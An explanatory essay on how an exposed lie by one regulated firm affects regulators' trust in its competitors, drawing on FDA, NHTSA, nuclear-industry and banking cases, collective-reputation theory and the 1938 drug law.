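# How one firm's deception changes the regulatory climate for its whole industry

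## What regulators take on trust from the firms they oversee

A regulator is a public body that decides whether firms in an industry may sell a product or run a service, and on what conditions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars and can force recalls, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees financial firms. Their powers differ, but they all rely largely on information that the firms supply. When a firm's false information comes to light, the regulator has to decide how much to keep trusting that firm. It may also have to reconsider its trust in the firm's competitors, which file the same kinds of papers and may have done nothing wrong.

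### Why regulators depend on the firm's own information

A regulator learns later, from a file, what the firm observed directly. A drug company runs or pays for the trials of its own drug. A robotaxi's cameras record the crash, a medical laboratory holds the results that show whether its test works, and a crypto exchange such as FTX, which collapsed in 2022, keeps its own account books. An AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, tests those models before anyone outside can use them. According to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), a guide for the agency's own staff, the main basis for approving a product is the data in the company's application.

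FDA inspects only a small share of the physicians who run clinical trials. One application for a brand-name drug can involve dozens or hundreds of trial sites, each with a physician in charge. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), an audit by the office that reviews federal agencies for Congress, found that FDA generally picks three to five of those physicians to inspect, usually after the research is over. The agency had about 100 inspectors for this work. One of its databases, which is incomplete, listed more than 350,000 physicians who run trials. No statute or regulation requires FDA to inspect any of them. Inspections peaked in fiscal year 2017 and had fallen by nearly half by 2023. Officials attributed the drop mostly to the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors.

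Limited FDA inspection of clinical trials is not new. PharmTech's *Report Raises Concern Over FDA's Clinical Trial Investigations Program* relayed a government estimate that the agency inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. Conditions seem unlikely to improve soon, as Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, described an agency still short of staff after the previous year's mass departures.

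Automated cars get even less scrutiny in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes that no standard method exists for evaluating the safety of the more automated vehicles. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report crashes in which the automated system was running within 30 seconds of the impact, so the company whose car crashed writes the report. Companies may also choose to publish an assessment of their own safety practices, and 33 had filed one by March 2026. In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell said that NHTSA had lost a quarter of its employees and that its automation office had at one point shrunk to four people.

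The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026) that the best available proxy for a vehicle's safety is the trustworthiness of the company behind it, because an outsider can study a crash afterwards but can hardly measure safety beforehand. Smith had argued earlier, in Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount*, that only the companies have the expertise, data and resources to explain why their cars are reasonably safe. But a company also supplies much of the evidence about its own trustworthiness, so a lie that nobody catches makes it look better.

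Inspecting a firm in person makes regulators less dependent on what the firm tells them, but they still have to take some things on trust. During the pandemic, FDA began to request documents remotely, and some of its inspectors told GAO that the delay gave a site time to edit records or create new ones before sending them. Even during a visit, the firm partly controls what inspectors see. Theranos, the blood-testing company whose technology did not work, allegedly misled the officials who visited its laboratory in 2013.

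### Candor and deception

Candor means telling a regulator what it needs to know, including the unfavorable parts, without waiting to be asked the exact question. British rules for financial firms come close to this definition. Principle 11 requires a firm to disclose to the FCA anything about itself that the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. The FCA's *SUP 15.6 Inaccurate, false or misleading information* requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information they give it is accurate and complete. Completeness is the harder requirement, because a firm can fail it even when every sentence it submits is true.

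American law is patchier. In 2022 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity and gas markets, proposed a single broad duty requiring anyone communicating with it to be accurate and not to "omit material information". McGuireWoods' *FERC Withdraws Duty of Candor NOPR, Warns Entities of Continuing Broad Obligations* (2025) recounts that the commission dropped the proposal in November 2025. In the withdrawal notice, FERC pointed to the many existing regulations that already forbid untruthful or incomplete communications. Broadcasting has a longer tradition of requiring candor because the Communications Act makes an applicant's character an element in licensing, as Brown explained in *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees*.

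Deception means causing a regulator to believe something false, and a firm can do it in three ways.

The plainest way for a firm to mislead a regulator is to make a false statement. In a 1990 decision, the FCC concluded that a radio company had inaccurately described its station manager as full-time.

A covering letter may be correct even when someone has invented or altered the measurements submitted with it. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported in 2026 that FDA had warned about outside testing facilities falsifying drug data. In such cases, the drug company that files the data may also be a victim.

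A firm can mislead its regulator by leaving out a fact that would change the regulator's judgment. In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the robotaxi company Cruise of doing this. The department said Cruise had shown it video of a car hitting a pedestrian but not of the car then dragging her. Cruise maintained that it had shared the full video.

Two other things can be mistaken for deceiving a regulator. One is sales talk, which firms aim at customers. In 2008 the laboratory company LabCorp sold a screening test for ovarian cancer called OvaSure, and medical groups objected that its promoters had overstated its benefits. Later evaluations found that only one positive result in fifteen was right. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Are In Vitro Diagnostic Tests, and How Are They Regulated?*, which describes the case, reports that no regulator reviews the marketing claims for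 tests that a laboratory develops and uses in-house. So the exaggeration did harm, or could have, without a regulator reviewing it, whereas the same claims in an application to a regulator would have been false statements.

The other case is an honest accident. A robotaxi brakes too late and injures a cyclist, and its operator sends the regulator the whole recording that night. The technology has failed, and the regulator may well ground the fleet, but the operator has not misled it. Smith describes how a company can still do right after such an accident by explaining what went wrong, how it is repairing the harm and what it has learned about other risks.

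A regulator can lose confidence in a careless firm even if the firm never lied. When FDA drafted its fraud policy, after eleven generic drug companies had submitted falsified data, several commenters asked the agency to act only where it could show intent. FDA declined, replying in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) that sloppiness and inadvertent errors can also make data unreliable. A pattern of such errors on important points may be reason enough to stop and check, while for an isolated error FDA may accept a correction.

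US courts have taken small lies to regulators seriously, even though such lies may affect no decision. In *Calumet Broadcasting Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, an appeals court relied on a Supreme Court ruling that even a useless deception can reveal a willingness to deceive the regulator. By this reasoning, the lie is evidence about the firm's unchecked statements. FDA's experience supports this. The agency says that in most instances where it found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, it went on to find them in others.

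### Regulator trust

Trust here means how far a regulator acts on a firm's word before checking it, which leaves evidence in the regulator's behavior. The FCA, for example, prefers to get information through an open and cooperative relationship with a firm, and uses its statutory powers when it appears that cooperation will not produce results. The switch from asking to compelling marks a drop in trust, and outsiders can sometimes date it.

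FDA scientists ordinarily review a company's data while inspectors sample a few sites. If the company's wrongdoing has raised a significant question about its data, FDA ordinarily intends to postpone the scientific review until it has established that the data are reliable. It publishes the names of such firms in its *Application Integrity Policy List*. To regain FDA's confidence, the company should cooperate with investigators, remove those involved from any authority over FDA matters, bring in outside consultants to search for further wrongdoing, and commit in writing to a plan of correction. FDA then inspects again.

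An agency may accept a firm's word because it believes the firm or because it has nobody to send. The three-to-five inspections per drug application reflect staffing as well as confidence, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. The level of checking at any one time is therefore weak evidence of trust. A change in checking soon after exposure (the moment when the deception becomes known to the regulator or the public) is better evidence, provided that the agency's budget and staff did not change at the same time. A short-staffed regulator also has fewer ways to show distrust, but even if it cannot check more, it can still refuse, delay or suspend approval, which would hurt the firm more than an extra inspection.

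### Regulatory climate

Regulator trust is one regulator's trust in one firm, whereas the regulatory climate is how regulators treat a whole industry. Four measures capture most of that climate.

| Measure | What to look at | Signs of a harsher climate |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and permits | Whether, how fast and on what conditions firms may sell or operate | Longer reviews, refusals, narrower permits |
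| Inspections and data demands | How often officials visit and which records firms must hand over | More visits, demands for raw data instead of summaries |
| Enforcement | Warning letters, fines, recalls, suspensions, prosecutions | More cases, or heavier penalties for similar conduct |
| New rules or laws | Binding requirements that did not exist before | Rules that cover firms with clean records |

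One firm's deception has changed the regulatory climate for its industry only if a measure changed for firms that had deceived nobody. The FCC (2002) revoked radio licenses held by one operator, James Kay, who had failed to answer its inquiries and had filed a pleading that lacked candor. That was severe enforcement, but by itself it is not evidence of a changed climate for other license holders. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order, by contrast, demanded data from every manufacturer at once. FERC's abandoned proposal does not count as a change in the rules, however much worry it caused while it was pending.

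Counts of new rules need the most care, because they treat a rule that has little effect on honest firms as equal to the much heavier burden of a rule that makes every firm run extra tests. MDDI (2005), a trade magazine for makers of medical devices, complained that FDA's fraud policy was catching device companies although generic drug manufacturers had committed the original misdeeds. The policy did cover device companies, because FDA had decided that it could not assume other kinds of application were less open to fraud. But it delays a firm's applications only when that firm's own conduct has thrown its data into doubt, so an honest device maker probably felt little effect.

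### What happens to a rival

A spillover is any effect of one firm's conduct on other firms in its industry, and spillovers run in two directions. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell 100,000 insulin pumps a year. Their regulator approves new models in about six months, based on a summary of the company's own battery tests. A former engineer then reveals that Alder made up its battery results, and the regulator freezes Alder's applications.

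Birch's tests were sound, but its pumps look much like Alder's. The regulator now wants Birch's raw battery records as well, and its next approval takes ten months. Some hospitals decide to wait before buying anyone's pump, and Birch loses 15,000 sales. This is the contagion effect, in which a rival loses because regulators or customers judge it to be like the firm that lied. Over the same months, 40,000 of Alder's customers switch to Birch. This is the competitive effect, in which a rival gains the customers, permits or standing that the deceiver loses.

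Birch ends the year with 125,000 sales. An observer who saw only that figure would conclude that Alder's disgrace was good for Birch and might miss the contagion. If the hospitals' doubts had cost Birch 50,000 sales instead, it would have finished at 90,000, and the same observer might have missed the competitive effect. Even with 125,000 sales, more than ever before, Birch faces a slower and more suspicious regulator. If Birch had known about the battery tests earlier, its response would have depended partly on which effect it expected to be larger. A company that expects to gain has a reason to report its rival, while one that expects the suspicion to spread may prefer to press the rival in private or say nothing.

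There are three possible answers to whether one firm's deception, once exposed, changes the regulatory climate for its whole industry. One is that it does, because competitors share regulators' trust and any one of them can use it up. Another is that each deceiver suffers the consequences alone, because regulators can tell firms apart and rivals gain what the deceiver loses. A third is that the effect is political, so the same lie may lead to a new law in one year and nothing in another, depending on public anger, lobbying and who holds office.

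## The case that regulator trust is shared by a whole industry

Birch, the honest maker of insulin pumps, lost some of its regulator's trust because Alder had lied. People who expect this to happen across whole industries start from how little a regulator can see. In 2002 the management scholars King, Lenox and Barnett coined the term "reputation commons" for a reputation that all firms in an industry share and that any one of them can damage. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that a commons exists when one firm's actions change what observers think of another, but not when observers can judge each firm's actions independently of its rivals' actions.

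Judging firms this way can be sound. Firms that make close substitutes tend to use similar processes, so news about one is evidence about the rest. Barnett and King mention contaminated spinach, which hurt sales of all salad products, including those of companies whose spinach was clean. A regulator that uncovers a lie also learns about its own methods. If a drug company's invented data got through three reviews, those reviews do not reliably catch invented data, and every rival's file went through the same kind of review. The regulator then has good reason to rely less on the rivals' paperwork, even if it thinks no worse of their honesty.

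### How newcomers inherit suspicion

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993 working paper; journal version 1996), the economist Jean Tirole modeled when it makes sense to judge a member by its group and how long that judgment can last. He wrote about corrupt officials and careless workers, but the model applies to regulated firms with little change.

In each period a regulator deals with a firm and chooses between two procedures. It can act on the firm's word, which works best if the firm is candid and worst if it lies, or it can use a slower procedure that a lie harms less. Some firms never lie, some always do, and the opportunists lie when it pays. The regulator knows the proportions but sees each firm's past only imperfectly: if a firm has lied before, the regulator knows it with probability x. An opportunist earns B in a period when the regulator trusts it and a smaller amount,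 b, when the regulator does not. Lying brings in an extra G either way. If δ is the weight that the firm gives to the next period compared with this one, an opportunist stays candid when

G < δ × x × (B − b)

The left side is the immediate gain from a lie. The right side is the trust the firm stands to lose, reduced because the regulator may never find out and the loss comes later.

The inequality applies only when the regulator trusts firms with clean records. If the regulator distrusts those firms too, every firm earns b whatever it does, so the right side falls to zero and all the opportunists lie. The regulator's distrust is then correct. An industry made up of the same firms can therefore be trusted or distrusted, depending on its past behavior.

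Tirole then supposes that for one period the gain from lying is so large that every opportunist lies, and that conditions then return to normal. The firms that lied have spoiled their records, so they go on lying. New firms enter with clean records, but the regulator cannot tell them from older firms whose lies it has missed, so it trusts neither. If the suspicion would take long enough to fade, a newcomer does better by lying now than by waiting for trust, and the next newcomers meet the same suspicion. Tirole says the newcomers suffer from the "original sin of their elders". A one-period crackdown has no lasting effect, because recovery takes a minimum number of clean periods.

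Tirole presents this as an example, not a general result. Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, found a similar asymmetry in a version with random shocks. A group with a strong reputation can keep it when conditions worsen, but better conditions may not help a group with a poor reputation.

The lasting damage in Tirole's model depends on the regulator not knowing how old a firm is, which real regulators usually do know. Tirole offers that assumption as a stand-in for not knowing how many chances a firm has had to cheat, which is closer to a regulator's position. FDA can look up when a company filed its first application, but not how many bad results the company had the opportunity to hide. The theory also requires the regulator to observe some but not all of a firm's conduct, because a regulator that saw everything would have no use for a group's reputation, and firms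 would have no reason to behave well if it saw nothing.

### One rule for everyone

An honest firm can also suffer for a rival's conduct without losing regulators' trust. Barnett and King point out that a common policy is easier to administer than one fitted to each firm, and that it leaves less room for corrupt favors. American water pollution rules, for example, often set guidelines industry by industry. Sometimes the government has no choice because it cannot find out who did the damage. When it could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to fund the cleanup program known as Superfund. Producers that had never dumped anything had to pay too, even if officials did not distrust them.

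A common rule applies even to firms that prove their honesty, unless it exempts them. Common rules are therefore a stronger argument that an industry shares a regulatory climate than that it shares regulators' trust. Regulators can also write rules that leave honest firms largely alone, as the FDA did with its fraud policy.

### Trust compared with a fishery

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people ruin a commons, such as shared land or waters, because each user keeps the whole gain from taking more and bears only part of the harm. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 with case studies of fisheries, forests and aquifers whose users had prevented this. They succeeded where they could agree on rules, monitor one another and enforce the rules. Barnett and King extend Ostrom's account to reputation, but trust differs from natural resources in ways that affect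 whether the same solution will work.

Regulator trust differs from a shared fishery, where every boat that lands fish leaves fewer for the others. Any number of honest firms can rely on that trust without depleting it, and their candor probably adds to it. A lie damages it only when exposed, but then one firm can do severe damage at once, which one boat cannot do to a fishery. Because rivals lose nothing until the lie is exposed, they can protect the industry's shared reputation either by preventing lies or by helping to keep them hidden.

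Fishers can sometimes keep an outsider's boat off the water. An industry can expel a dishonest firm from its association, but the firm goes on selling the same kind of product, and its next lie may still make the regulator doubt the other firms. Only the regulator can shut it out completely, by taking away its license. In many industries, antitrust law also forbids competitors from controlling and punishing each other through a central body.

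Fish stocks can recover when fishing stops, but trust returns only if the regulator keeps seeing good evidence, and in Tirole's model it may never return. Nuclear power offers a little more hope. Barnett and King wrote in 2008 that US regulators had approved no new nuclear plant since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a reactor core partly melted. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) records that two new reactors have since begun operating at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. But construction costs and the demand for power also affected how many plants anyone wanted to build, so the long gap is a poor measure of distrust.

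An industry can also use publicity to improve its reputation without improving its conduct, whereas a village can't restock a shared lake that way. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, treat this as the main reason to doubt that Ostrom's findings apply to industry reputation. If firms can repair their shared reputation by impressing outsiders, they may never start monitoring one another.

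### A worked example of hiding

Suppose an industry has five equal firms, and one has had an incident its regulator does not know about. Hiding the incident saves the firm $40 million in delays and repairs. The chance of exposure is one half. Exposure costs the firm a $20 million penalty and costs the industry $200 million in lost trust, a loss the five firms share equally.

The firm's share of the lost trust is 40, so it would lose 60 in all if exposed. At a chance of one half, it expects to lose 30. Since it gains 40 by hiding the incident, it hides it. The five firms together expect to lose half of 220, or 110. Each of the four rivals expects to lose 20 because of an incident that it did not cause and has not heard of.

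| Case | Firm's loss if exposed | Expected loss | Gain from hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, penalty 20, chance of exposure 1/2 | 60 | 30 | 40 | Hide |
| One firm, penalty 20, chance of exposure 1/2 | 220 | 110 | 40 | Tell |
| Five firms, penalty 50, chance of exposure 1/2 | 90 | 45 | 40 | Tell |
| Five firms, penalty 20, chance of exposure 3/4 | 60 | 45 | 40 | Tell |

A sole firm tells the regulator because it would bear the whole loss of trust. In general, a firm hides when its gain is larger than the chance of exposure times the sum of the penalty and its own share of the lost trust. At the original penalty and chance of exposure, candor is the better choice only for a firm that bears more than 30% of the lost trust. If each firm's share of the loss is proportional to its size, a market leader with half the industry would tell the regulator and a small newcomer would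 hide. *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman, 2012) reaches a compatible result for a single firm choosing the quality of its product. The firm chooses high quality when penalties are large, when it cares a good deal about future business and when bad products are likely to lead to disasters.

The argument depends mostly on the figure of 200, which anyone who thinks that only the deceiver loses would put close to zero. If it were zero, the firm would expect to lose only 10 and would still hide, so a firm's decision to hide is no evidence that trust is shared. The shared loss does, however, give the rivals a reason to act. Together they expect to lose 80, so they would gain by paying anything less than that for inspections certain to prevent the hiding.

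### Rivals who inspect each other

Each firm would rather its rivals paid for the inspections, and competitors have reason to suspect one another's motives. After a 1995 scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte, California, some clothing firms tried to form an alliance against sweatshops. According to Yue and Ingram, the efforts failed because competitors suspected the alliance was another kind of backroom competition. Another problem is that the firms with the most to hide gain the most from joining a weak program. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which could not expel members, attracted firms from the dirtier parts of the business.

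*Sustaining Group Reputation*, which describes a laboratory experiment on trade between strangers, identifies two tools a group has that a lone trader lacks. Its members can share information about one another and punish their own. The nuclear industry and the banks of nineteenth-century New York used both.

#### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. William Lee, its founding chairman, explained why at a public meeting of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. He said that the industry had wrongly equated safety with obeying regulations and that utilities now understood their "interdependence", according to the NRC's transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). Lee also said that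 "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", a remark that Barnett and King take from Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Full reviews have typically involved 18 to 25 experts, some on loan from other utilities, and smaller teams visit in between. Reviewers watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, look for weaknesses in management and maintenance, and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the results in person. If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that suspension had "never been needed" but would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. The industry's collective insurer also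 reads INPO's evaluations. In the worked example's terms, the visits raise the chance that someone finds the problem, and the threat to the utility's insurance raises the penalty.

By INPO's figures, the typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Rees judged self-regulation in the industry a surprising success. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement INPO caused.

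INPO has had several advantages that are rare elsewhere. Every company that operates or builds a US commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously since the beginning, so none has had the benefits without the inspections. Utilities competed with one another much less in 1979 than firms in most industries do, and even now members may not use INPO's information for commercial advantage. INPO also has a regulator behind it. When its staff find something that a utility must report to the NRC, they tell the utility so that it can make the report itself. If it doesn't, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out, according to the NRC report. Most self-regulation does less to police a competitor's candor.

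The public, however, sees neither the grades nor the reports. Andrew King, one of the three scholars who named the reputation commons, argues in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that self-regulation needs credible sanctions, sophisticated stakeholders, transparency and third-party verification. INPO has the sanctions and an informed insurer, but outsiders have to take much of the rest on trust. King worries that regulators and others may give such programs "undue credence".

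Private pressure did little to improve the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter that the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric Company (1988), sent to the NRC. INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, a 5, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive, and the next evaluation, in October 1986, raised the grade only to 4. The NRC had also criticized the plant's management. On March 31, 1987, 27 months after INPO's warning, it ordered the plant to shut down following reports of operators sleeping on shift.

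Pate's account of those months mentions attitude problems and poor supervision, but no sleeping operators before the shutdown order. Even after the order, when INPO asked to see the company's interviews with staff in December 1987, the company at first refused. The interviews suggested that the problems were more widespread and more serious than the company had told INPO, and one person described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company's management accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response. Peer inspectors may know the business better than a regulator's staff, but they too depend on what the firm tells them.

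#### The New York Clearing House

Banks founded the New York Clearing House Association in 1853 to settle checks and notes among themselves. Depositors could not judge whether a particular bank was sound, so when a few banks failed, people rushed to withdraw their money from the others. These runs could ruin a sound bank by forcing it to sell its assets at a steep discount. Yue and Ingram describe this shared risk as a reputation commons, and the clearing house as the banks' remedy.

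During panics, the members at first pooled their reserves, which let reckless banks count on the others' cash and gave careful banks nothing for contributing. From the 1870s the association used loan certificates instead. A member could borrow certificates and use them to settle its debts to other members, which left it more cash for its depositors. The borrower paid 6% to 10% interest to the banks that lent, so prudent banks profited from helping and weak banks had a reason to borrow only when necessary.

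Member banks reported their condition to the association every week, and it could audit their books at any time, for instance after a rumor. It could also suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis. There were only 50 to 60 members, all in one city, so the bankers knew each other's business and had to face each other after a crisis. Yue and Ingram estimate that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56%, adjusting for the kinds of bank that chose to join. Failures also fell among Manhattan's commercial banks as a whole, to a rate no higher than under government regulation after 1914.

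These results support the idea that outsiders' confidence can be a resource shared by a whole industry and that rivals can protect it by inspecting each other. They are weaker evidence about regulators, because the confidence involved was depositors' and the government at the time offered no remedy of its own for panics.

The clearing house failed when a panic involved firms outside its membership. By the 1890s trust companies, which had begun by managing the money of the rich, were competing with banks for deposits. The association kept them out and refused to help them in the panic of 1907. The crisis deepened, since failures among nonmembers could frighten depositors too. Critics were already accusing the association of issuing illegal money, because its certificates had begun to circulate in place of currency. The crisis strengthened the case for reform, and in 1914 the new Federal Reserve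 ended the clearing house's role as a regulator. Modern antitrust law would stand in the way of similar powers today, so Yue and Ingram suggest studying substitutes such as independent third-party certification and programs that industries run in partnership with the government.

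## The case that each deceiver pays alone, and the case that politics decides

Some people expect only the deceiving firm to face consequences, because regulators can examine firms individually. Nineteenth-century depositors ran on sound banks because they could not inspect any bank. A regulator licenses and inspects firms one at a time and fines the one that broke the rule, so it has less reason than a depositor to blame a whole industry for one member's lie. Others think that trust explains little either way, and that a scandal changes the rules only when officials already have a proposal waiting and the politics allow it.

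### Judging each firm by its own record

The best-developed theory of treating firms individually is responsive regulation, the idea that a regulator should match its severity to each firm's behavior. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argued for combining persuasion with sanctions. They thought American regulation was often ineffective despite being more adversarial in tone than regulation elsewhere.

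Their approach is usually drawn as a pyramid. At the base, officials try to persuade the firm. Above that come warnings, then fines and prosecution, and at the tip the firm loses its license. Braithwaite, in an online summary also titled *Responsive Regulation*, explains that regulators should presume in favor of the gentler steps until those fail. Firms cooperate at the base because they can see that the regulator is able to impose harsher penalties.

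The political scientist John Scholz gave a game-theoretic reason why this might work. In a single encounter, a firm saves money by evading the rules, and a regulator that expects evasion enforces them to the letter. Both would do better if the firm complied and the regulator relaxed enforcement. When they meet repeatedly, the regulator can play tit-for-tat, relaxing after the firm complies and cracking down after it evades. Scholz concluded in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* that enforcement has to be "at once vengeful and forgiving", and that firms must care enough about future encounters to give up the immediate savings.

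Both theories have an implication for a deceiver's rivals, though neither sets out to explain what happens to them. The regulator plays a separate game with each company. If Alder makes up its battery results, the regulator cracks down on Alder and treats Birch as usual, because only Alder has evaded. The regulator also has practical reasons to treat the two separately. If it punished Birch for Alder's lie, Birch would gain nothing from being honest, which is how distrusted industries get stuck in Tirole's account. And if it froze both companies' pumps, hospitals would have no other supplier.

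Ayres and Braithwaite did, however, propose a second pyramid for whole industries, in which a government lets an industry regulate itself and imposes binding rules if that fails. One firm's lie might be enough to persuade officials that self-regulation has failed.

### How an honest firm proves it is honest

A good record takes years to build, and after a scandal Birch may need to prove itself within weeks. Economists call an action that can do this a signal. Michael Spence's 1973 work on job applicants supplied the basic condition: a signal separates the good from the bad only if it is more expensive for the bad. For a regulated firm, this means

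cost to an honest firm < value of being trusted < cost to a deceiver

Suppose that faster approval is worth $12 million to a pump maker. Birch invites the regulator to take pumps at random from its warehouse and test the batteries. The test costs Birch $3 million in staff time and delayed shipments, so Birch comes out $9 million ahead. Alder could make the same offer at the same cost, but its batteries are bad. If the test reveals the defect, Alder loses the faster approval and pays another $48 million in recalls and penalties, for a total of $60 million. With an 80% chance of discovery, its expected loss is 80% of $60 million, or $48 million, against a gain of $9 million. Alder therefore declines to make the offer, and the regulator can infer that its batteries are probably bad.

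If each company chooses which pumps to send, Alder picks its best ones, and the chance of discovery falls to 10%. Its expected loss is then only $6 million, so it makes the same offer as Birch, and the regulator can no longer tell them apart. With these figures, copying Birch's offer is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 15%.

Volden and Wiseman describe two markets in which proof was this weak. In the late 1990s, many online companies claimed to protect their customers' privacy to a high standard. Outsiders could almost never verify the claim, and a careless company could make it at no cost. The second market was for securities built from bundles of loans. From late 2001, four US banking regulators let private agencies' ratings influence how much capital a bank had to hold against these securities. Banks could shop around for a good rating, so a bank with weak loans could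 get one almost as easily as a bank with sound loans. When many of the loans failed in the mid-2000s, banks had too little capital to cover their debts.

In the baseline case of Volden and Wiseman's model, a firm makes the low-quality product whatever standard the government announces, because nobody outside can observe its choices and no lawsuit or activist threatens it. A signal therefore works only if someone other than the firm controls the check. Even then, Birch spends $3 million that it would have kept if Alder had been honest. The deceiver therefore does not pay alone, though Birch's 40,000 new customers largely make up for the expense.

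A harder problem is that tit-for-tat needs a regulator that knows what a firm did last, and Alder's lie has shown that this regulator's checks can fail. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the strategy's success may also depend on whether the regulator has built up the capacity to keep the law in line with people's moral views.

Defenders can reply that a regulator that no longer trusts its old checks can run better ones, which honest firms will pass. On this view, Birch's next approval takes ten months, but the one after that takes six again. The reply is good if the regulator has enough inspectors, but an agency that visits three to five trial sites per drug application would need a long time to clear every company in an industry.

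### A proposal waiting for a disaster

Both accounts so far treat the regulator as an observer deciding whom to believe. Legislators, who write the laws regulators enforce, also respond to other things. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up an idea when they do. He described three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice; proposals that specialists refine, often for years; and politics, such as the public mood, elections and the strength of interest groups. When the streams come together, a policy window opens, usually for a short time. Advocates who have a proposal ready can then present it as the answer to the current problem.

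A scandal can create an opportunity to change the rules, but they stay as they were if nobody has a proposal or no majority wants one. The standard example of such an opportunity in American drug regulation is Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavored medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937.

#### The elixir deaths of 1937

Sulfanilamide, sold as tablets and powder, effectively treated streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and shipped it across the country that September. The law did not require safety tests.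 *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the deaths at 105. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It had legal grounds to seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". An elixir contains alcohol, and this one had none, so the product was misbranded.

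Massengill did not deceive a regulator about the drug's safety, because it did not have to tell regulators anything about it. The case is evidence of how a disaster leads to a law, and it is relevant to deception only to the extent that an exposed lie angers people in the same way.

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Roosevelt signed in June 1938, is usually explained as a response to the deaths. According to FDA's own history, the public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin used the act as a case for examining this kind of explanation, which they described as commonplace among scholars of regulation. Carpenter's 2010 history of the agency, *Reputation and Power*, rejects the idea that catastrophe itself produced the law. According to a review in Asterisk, the book credits the law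 mainly to FDA and its allies in Congress, who shaped the public's understanding of the crisis.

The press at first played the deaths down as a problem of Black patients in the South. According to another review of the book, Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, this changed when Henry Wallace distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl whom the elixir had killed. Wallace was the secretary of agriculture, and his department then included FDA. FDA officials used the moment to argue that the government should license every new drug before anyone could sell it.

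By then, Congress had been considering a bill for more than four years. It was introduced in June 1933, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the original bill and admitted he was a biased judge of the result. The Senate passed one version in 1935 and another in March 1937, six months before Massengill shipped the elixir. Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass.

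Cavers also saw little public outcry. The *New York Times* apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act became law, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

Interest groups kept fighting over the food and drug bill after the deaths. In January 1938 the House voted 107 to 10 for a separate bill that left the policing of food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission rather than FDA, as makers of packaged medicines wanted. Apple growers, worried about limits on the lead and arsenic left by their sprays, won a provision in the main bill that made it easier for courts to block the department's regulations. Wallace wrote that keeping the old law would be better than passing the new one with that provision. The House passed the bill anyway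 on June 1, and negotiators from the two chambers then softened the provision.

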